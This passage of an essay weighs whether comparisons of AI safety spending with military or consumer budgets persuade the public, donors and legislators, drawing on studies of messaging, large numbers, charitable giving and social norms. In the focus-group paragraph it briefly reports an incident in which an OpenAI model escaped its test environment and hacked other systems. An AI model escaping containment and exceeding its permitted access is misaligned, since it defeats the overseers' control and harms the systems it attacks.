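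Alexander thinks something like this later happened in politics. *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds*, from 2025, describes how a cryptocurrency campaign group raised $260 million for the 2024 elections, mostly from a handful of investors and companies, while the best-known single-issue group had raised $87 million. Candidates supported by the cryptocurrency group won 85% of their primaries, and both parties became friendlier to the industry. The change in the parties is better evidence of the group's influence than the 85%, which is weak evidence because the group also gave money to politicians who were certain to win.

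Other explanations are less encouraging. Legislators may spend little on AI safety because they think the risk is tiny, as Lee believes many do. Pointing out how little they spend won't change their minds, since they already think a small budget is appropriate. Or they may care less about future generations than the advocate does. 80,000 Hours considers this kind of neglect good for a donor, because someone who values a cause far more than most people do should expect to find cheap opportunities that others have left. But a legislator who doesn't share the donor's values has no reason to find those opportunities attractive.

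Finally, a field may lack good people or projects rather than money. Alexander suspects this is true of think tanks, and one reader of the draft letter gave it as the reason the US spends so little on alignment. Another reader disagreed and said a billion dollars could easily be spent on better tests of AI models and research into how they work. In a reply to *Against neglectedness*, someone who had worked on the 80,000 Hours framework suggested measuring a field's effective resources by the square root of the product of its funding and talent. By that measure, if a field's funding grows twentyfold while its staff stays the same, its effective resources grow only about 4.5-fold, and the most useful addition may be another researcher.

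## Whether such comparisons persuade

No one seems to have run an experiment on whether spending comparisons persuade people, or on any other message about how little money goes to AI safety or existential risk. The available evidence is indirect and comes from tests of other messages about AI and from research on large numbers, charitable giving and social norms.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which messages about AI would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk came last overall, and last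 or second-last in most groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

The existential risk messages ranked last. No theme was about spending, but the result matters because a spending comparison only works on people who want the risk reduced. Someone who finds extinction far-fetched can hear that the world spends less on preventing it than on ice cream and consider that reasonable. Because the method forces people to choose between messages, the ranking shows only that they preferred the other themes. The existential risk messages may still have had some effect.

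Focus groups in 2026 suggest that people may need evidence of the danger before a spending comparison can persuade them. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, in July and August. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because the AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script replaced the warnings with a real incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others. This script persuaded many more people, although Engagious also changed other parts of it, so the incident may not explain the whole improvement. A spending comparison gives no evidence that the danger is real, so it would probably have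 done little to persuade the conservatives in the first round.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at a Harvard book talk that included a question about how much priority people gave to reducing AI risk. Such a survey can measure the effect of the whole event but can't isolate the effect of one argument within it.

### Dividing money among risks

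One experiment involved spending on existential risks, though it did not include spending comparisons. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, asked 2,072 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million among three independent threats to humanity. For each threat, participants saw the chance of disaster and how much spending the whole budget on it would reduce that chance. Humanity has to survive all three, so its overall chance of survival is the product of the three separate chances. Surprisingly, raising the chance of surviving one threat from 4% to 9% does more good than raising another from 40% to 80%, because the first more than doubles the overall chance and the second only doubles it.

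Participants rightly gave more money to threats that money could easily reduce. But they spread it too evenly, and gave too little to the threats that humanity was least likely to survive. Presenting chances of survival instead of chances of disaster didn't help, and neither did adding the factor by which full funding would multiply each chance. Of the people who saw that factor, 59% failed a check question, compared with about a third in the other versions.

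Elga and colleagues conclude that the presentation made little difference. One of their tests could not have detected a difference, because it compared average shares, and the average share of three threats is always a third. Allocations did correlate closely across the three versions (0.83 to 0.90). But their correlation with the best possible allocations fell from 0.74 in the original version to 0.52 in both of the others, so if anything, the new wording made people's decisions slightly worse.

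Because the total was fixed, participants didn't have to decide whether existential risk deserved more money than something else, so the experiment can't show whether the ice cream comparison persuades people. It does suggest that people persuaded to spend more might not spend the money well. Since participants liked even splits, people might also respond to a comparison between two similar budgets, such as those for biological and chemical weapons, but this is a guess.

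### Understanding the numbers

There is better evidence that comparisons help people understand figures. *Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News* (Barrio, Goldstein and Hofman, 2016) used crowdsourcing to produce short sentences that put figures from news articles in perspective with a ratio, a rank or a change of unit. In three randomised experiments with over 3,200 participants, these sentences substantially improved people's ability to remember figures they had read, estimate ones they hadn't, and notice when the researchers had altered one. *To Put That in Perspective* (Riederer, Hofman and Goldstein, 2018) gives the typical example that 695,000 square kilometres is about the size of Texas.

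This may be part of why the McDonald's line spread. Few people can judge how much $1.4 million is for a treaty office, but "less than a restaurant" is easy to remember. The ice cream line is less informative. Both $100 million and $50 billion are less than the world spends on ice cream, so a listener learns almost nothing about the size of the safety budget, whereas the Texas sentence does give people the size of the area.

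People also confuse millions, billions and trillions. Boyce-Jacino, Peters and colleagues (2022), in *Large numbers cause magnitude neglect*, ran four experiments with about 400 people each. In March 2020 they asked people to rate from 0 to 100 how well a COVID relief measure would address the economic damage. Some rated a national package of either $100 billion or $2 trillion, while others rated a payment of either $1,200 or $24,000 per person. The larger sum was twenty times the smaller in both cases, but it raised ratings by about 36 points for individual payments and only about 10 for national packages.

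In two further experiments, participants saw the costs of eight government programmes and then ranked them from memory. Those who had seen national totals put about 18 of the 28 pairs in the right order, compared with 14 expected from guessing. In one experiment, showing costs per person instead raised the score from 17.9 to 19.2. In the other, the researchers gave costs in "capitol domes", a deliberately odd unit equal to the $20 million estimated material cost of the dome on the US Capitol, and the score rose from 18.3 to 19.9. Smaller numbers helped even in an unfamiliar unit, though only by one or two pairs.

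The dome worked because participants saw every programme in the same unit. Ord's two famous comparisons use different units, so a listener can't tell whether the BWC's office gets more or less than AI safety. Cao, Spatharioti and colleagues (2023) point out in *Comparing scalable strategies for generating numerical perspectives* that the best unit also depends on where a number appears.

Clearer numbers won't always help the advocate. In the last of the four experiments, people choosing which of two programmes to fund picked the cheaper one 69% of the time when they saw costs per person and 63% when they saw national totals. *Too Big to Comprehend?* (2019) similarly reports that support for a government spending proposal was about the same whether people saw a total of $718 million or $718 billion, but that support did depend on the cost when the researchers presented it in a different format.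 An advocate can make $150 million for AI safety look tiny by pointing out that it is about 44 cents per American, but the $310 billion that Jones recommends is more than $900 per American.

### An opportunity or a warning sign

Someone who understands that a cause gets almost no money may conclude either that other people have overlooked it, so a gift would do unusual good, or that they considered it and weren't impressed.

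Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson (2018), in *When the relatively poor prosper*, found that students at the University of Nottingham favoured the cause with less money. The students earned £4 by pressing keys, then saw two donation jars, one for a heart charity and one for a cancer charity. They could keep the money or give some to either. When one jar was 20% full and the other 80% full, the emptier one received about £120 in total and the fuller one about £90. In a repeat with 124 students, they gave an average of £1.25 to the emptier jar and £0.75 to the fuller one.

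Sympathy seems to explain this better than calculations of impact. In another study, 166 people gave to one of five schools, each trying to raise £130 for fruit trees within two weeks. One school was just £10 short, so a single gift could secure its trees. Another was £120 short, far more than any participant could give, yet 91 people chose it. Bradley and colleagues then asked a smaller group for their reasons. Of the 33 who preferred the school furthest behind, 22 mentioned its disadvantage and only one mentioned making a difference. These people responded to neglect, but not because they expected their money to achieve more.

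The participants could also compare causes side by side, and had little reason to think one less deserving. The schools even had identical inspection reports. The finding is therefore more relevant to a comparison between the biological and chemical weapons treaties than to one with McDonald's, which isn't a rival charity.

Bradley and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the opposite result. Students were 2.3% more likely to give to two student funds if they heard that 64% of past students had contributed than if they heard 46%. One explanation is that people treat earlier donations as a sign of quality. Even in the fruit tree study, a few people preferred a school that had already passed its target because it had raised the most. Bradley and colleagues suggest that donors favor causes with more support when they benefit directly, as students do from a student fund, and causes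 with less support when they don't. It is unclear which pattern applies to existential risk, since everyone benefits from reducing it but no one can see the benefit.

How people react to these comparisons probably depends on what else they know. An effective altruist who has read the case for AI safety already has reasons to think the work is worthwhile, so "almost nobody funds this" sounds like an opportunity. A foundation officer new to the field might wonder why other foundations turned it down. A legislator might assume that an office with a tiny budget doesn't have much to do.

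Audiences differ in how they respond to evidence of effectiveness. *The many obstacles to effective giving* reports that self-described effective altruists overwhelmingly chose the most effective option, while some ordinary donors stuck to personal favourites even after learning which charities did more good. *The Effect of Effectiveness* describes a mailing in which the charity Freedom from Hunger added scientific evidence of its impact to some letters. The evidence made no difference overall, but among recent donors, those who had given large sums became more likely to give again and those who had given small sums became less likely.

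Telling people that almost nobody funds existential risk work might also make not funding it seem normal. Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues tested a similar idea in Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park, where visitors were stealing fossilised wood (*Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, 2006). The researchers left marked pieces along three paths and rotated four signs at the entrances over five weeks, during which 2,655 visitors passed.

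| Message on the sign | Marked pieces stolen |
|---|---|
| Many past visitors have removed wood | 7.92% (19 of 240) |
| The vast majority of past visitors have left the wood | 5.00% (15 of 300) |
| Please leave the wood | 5.33% (16 of 300) |
| Please don't remove the wood | 1.67% (5 of 300) |

This evidence that complaining about bad behaviour encourages it is weaker than it first appears. Every path had a sign, so the sign about past thefts may have increased stealing or just failed to prevent it. The difference between 7.92% and 5.00% was not statistically significant, and a single visitor could have taken several pieces. The plain request not to take wood clearly did best.

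An advocate is safer mentioning what people approve of as well as what they do, for example by citing the survey in which 70% of AI researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

### What legislators hear

Politicians constantly hear demands like "Spend money on this! If you don't, it'll be catastrophic!", as one reader of the *Statement on AI Inconsistency* put it. The draft letter compares alignment spending with the military budget. The reader said politicians have to ignore most of these demands, and preferred a statement that simply called for a stop to apocalyptic AI.

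The letter's author agreed about the politicians, but thought a comparison would be harder to dismiss than a warning. Many experts had already signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A government can agree with that, fund a small safety institute and feel it has done enough. That is harder to do when a letter compares its safety budget with $800 billion for the military, because a token sum would still look small. The author also argued that different arguments persuade different people, and that experts lose almost nothing by signing.

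This is a good reason to think that a legislator who took the letter seriously would find it hard to satisfy with a small budget, but only a weak reason to think that legislators would take it seriously. They may find a demand easier to ignore if no realistic budget could meet it. The conservatives in the Engagious groups distrusted "more regulation" in general but were more open to specific rules, such as requiring AI companies to report worrying incidents. A request for a set sum for a particular office, like IFP's proposals for CAISI, might also benefit from being specific.

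Since Ord published the McDonald's comparison, the BWC office's budget has grown by half. US prices rose by roughly a quarter over the same period, so inflation could account for about half of the increase. The rest might be due to COVID-19, ordinary bargaining between the treaty's members, or advocates who used the comparison. To find out, a researcher could look for diplomats who cited it in budget talks, or check whether the budgets of similar treaty offices grew as fast without such a comparison.

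Such modest growth also doesn't show that the comparison failed, because it mostly reached readers and podcast listeners, not the diplomats who set the budget. If it persuaded some of those readers and listeners to work on biosecurity, that wouldn't appear in the UN's accounts.

### Rewriting an AI safety comparison

The draft letter's comparison, in brief, is this:

> The US spends $800 billion a year on its military but less than $0.1 billion on AI safety.

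The sentence has no date, and it compares government spending with a figure based mostly on charitable grants. The comparator is also a poor one, because a larger army doesn't create a need for more AI safety research. Capabilities spending may well do so. A better version would be:

Estimates available in December 2026 suggest that for every $1,000 companies worldwide spend on making AI more powerful, donors give less than $1 to prevent an AI catastrophe. Including safety work by companies and governments might raise that to about $10.

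These ratios are based on $170 million in grants, a deliberately low $200 billion for capabilities, and $2 billion for safety. The safety figure is the high estimate and covers only the US, so the $10 figure is very rough.

The new version is much easier to defend. Someone who repeats it in 2028 will know to check the figures, and it already allows for companies' safety teams, which a critic might bring up. Both sums are in a unit small enough to picture, and the listener can see how they are related.

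This comparison is also less dramatic, because the gap is about 1,000 to 1, or 100 to 1 on the broader count, instead of 8,000 to 1. The wording is more than twice as long, and people who retell it will probably drop the second sentence. The comparison may also have less effect on legislators. Congress sets the military budget but doesn't decide what companies invest, so a legislator could reasonably answer that the companies should pay for safety themselves.
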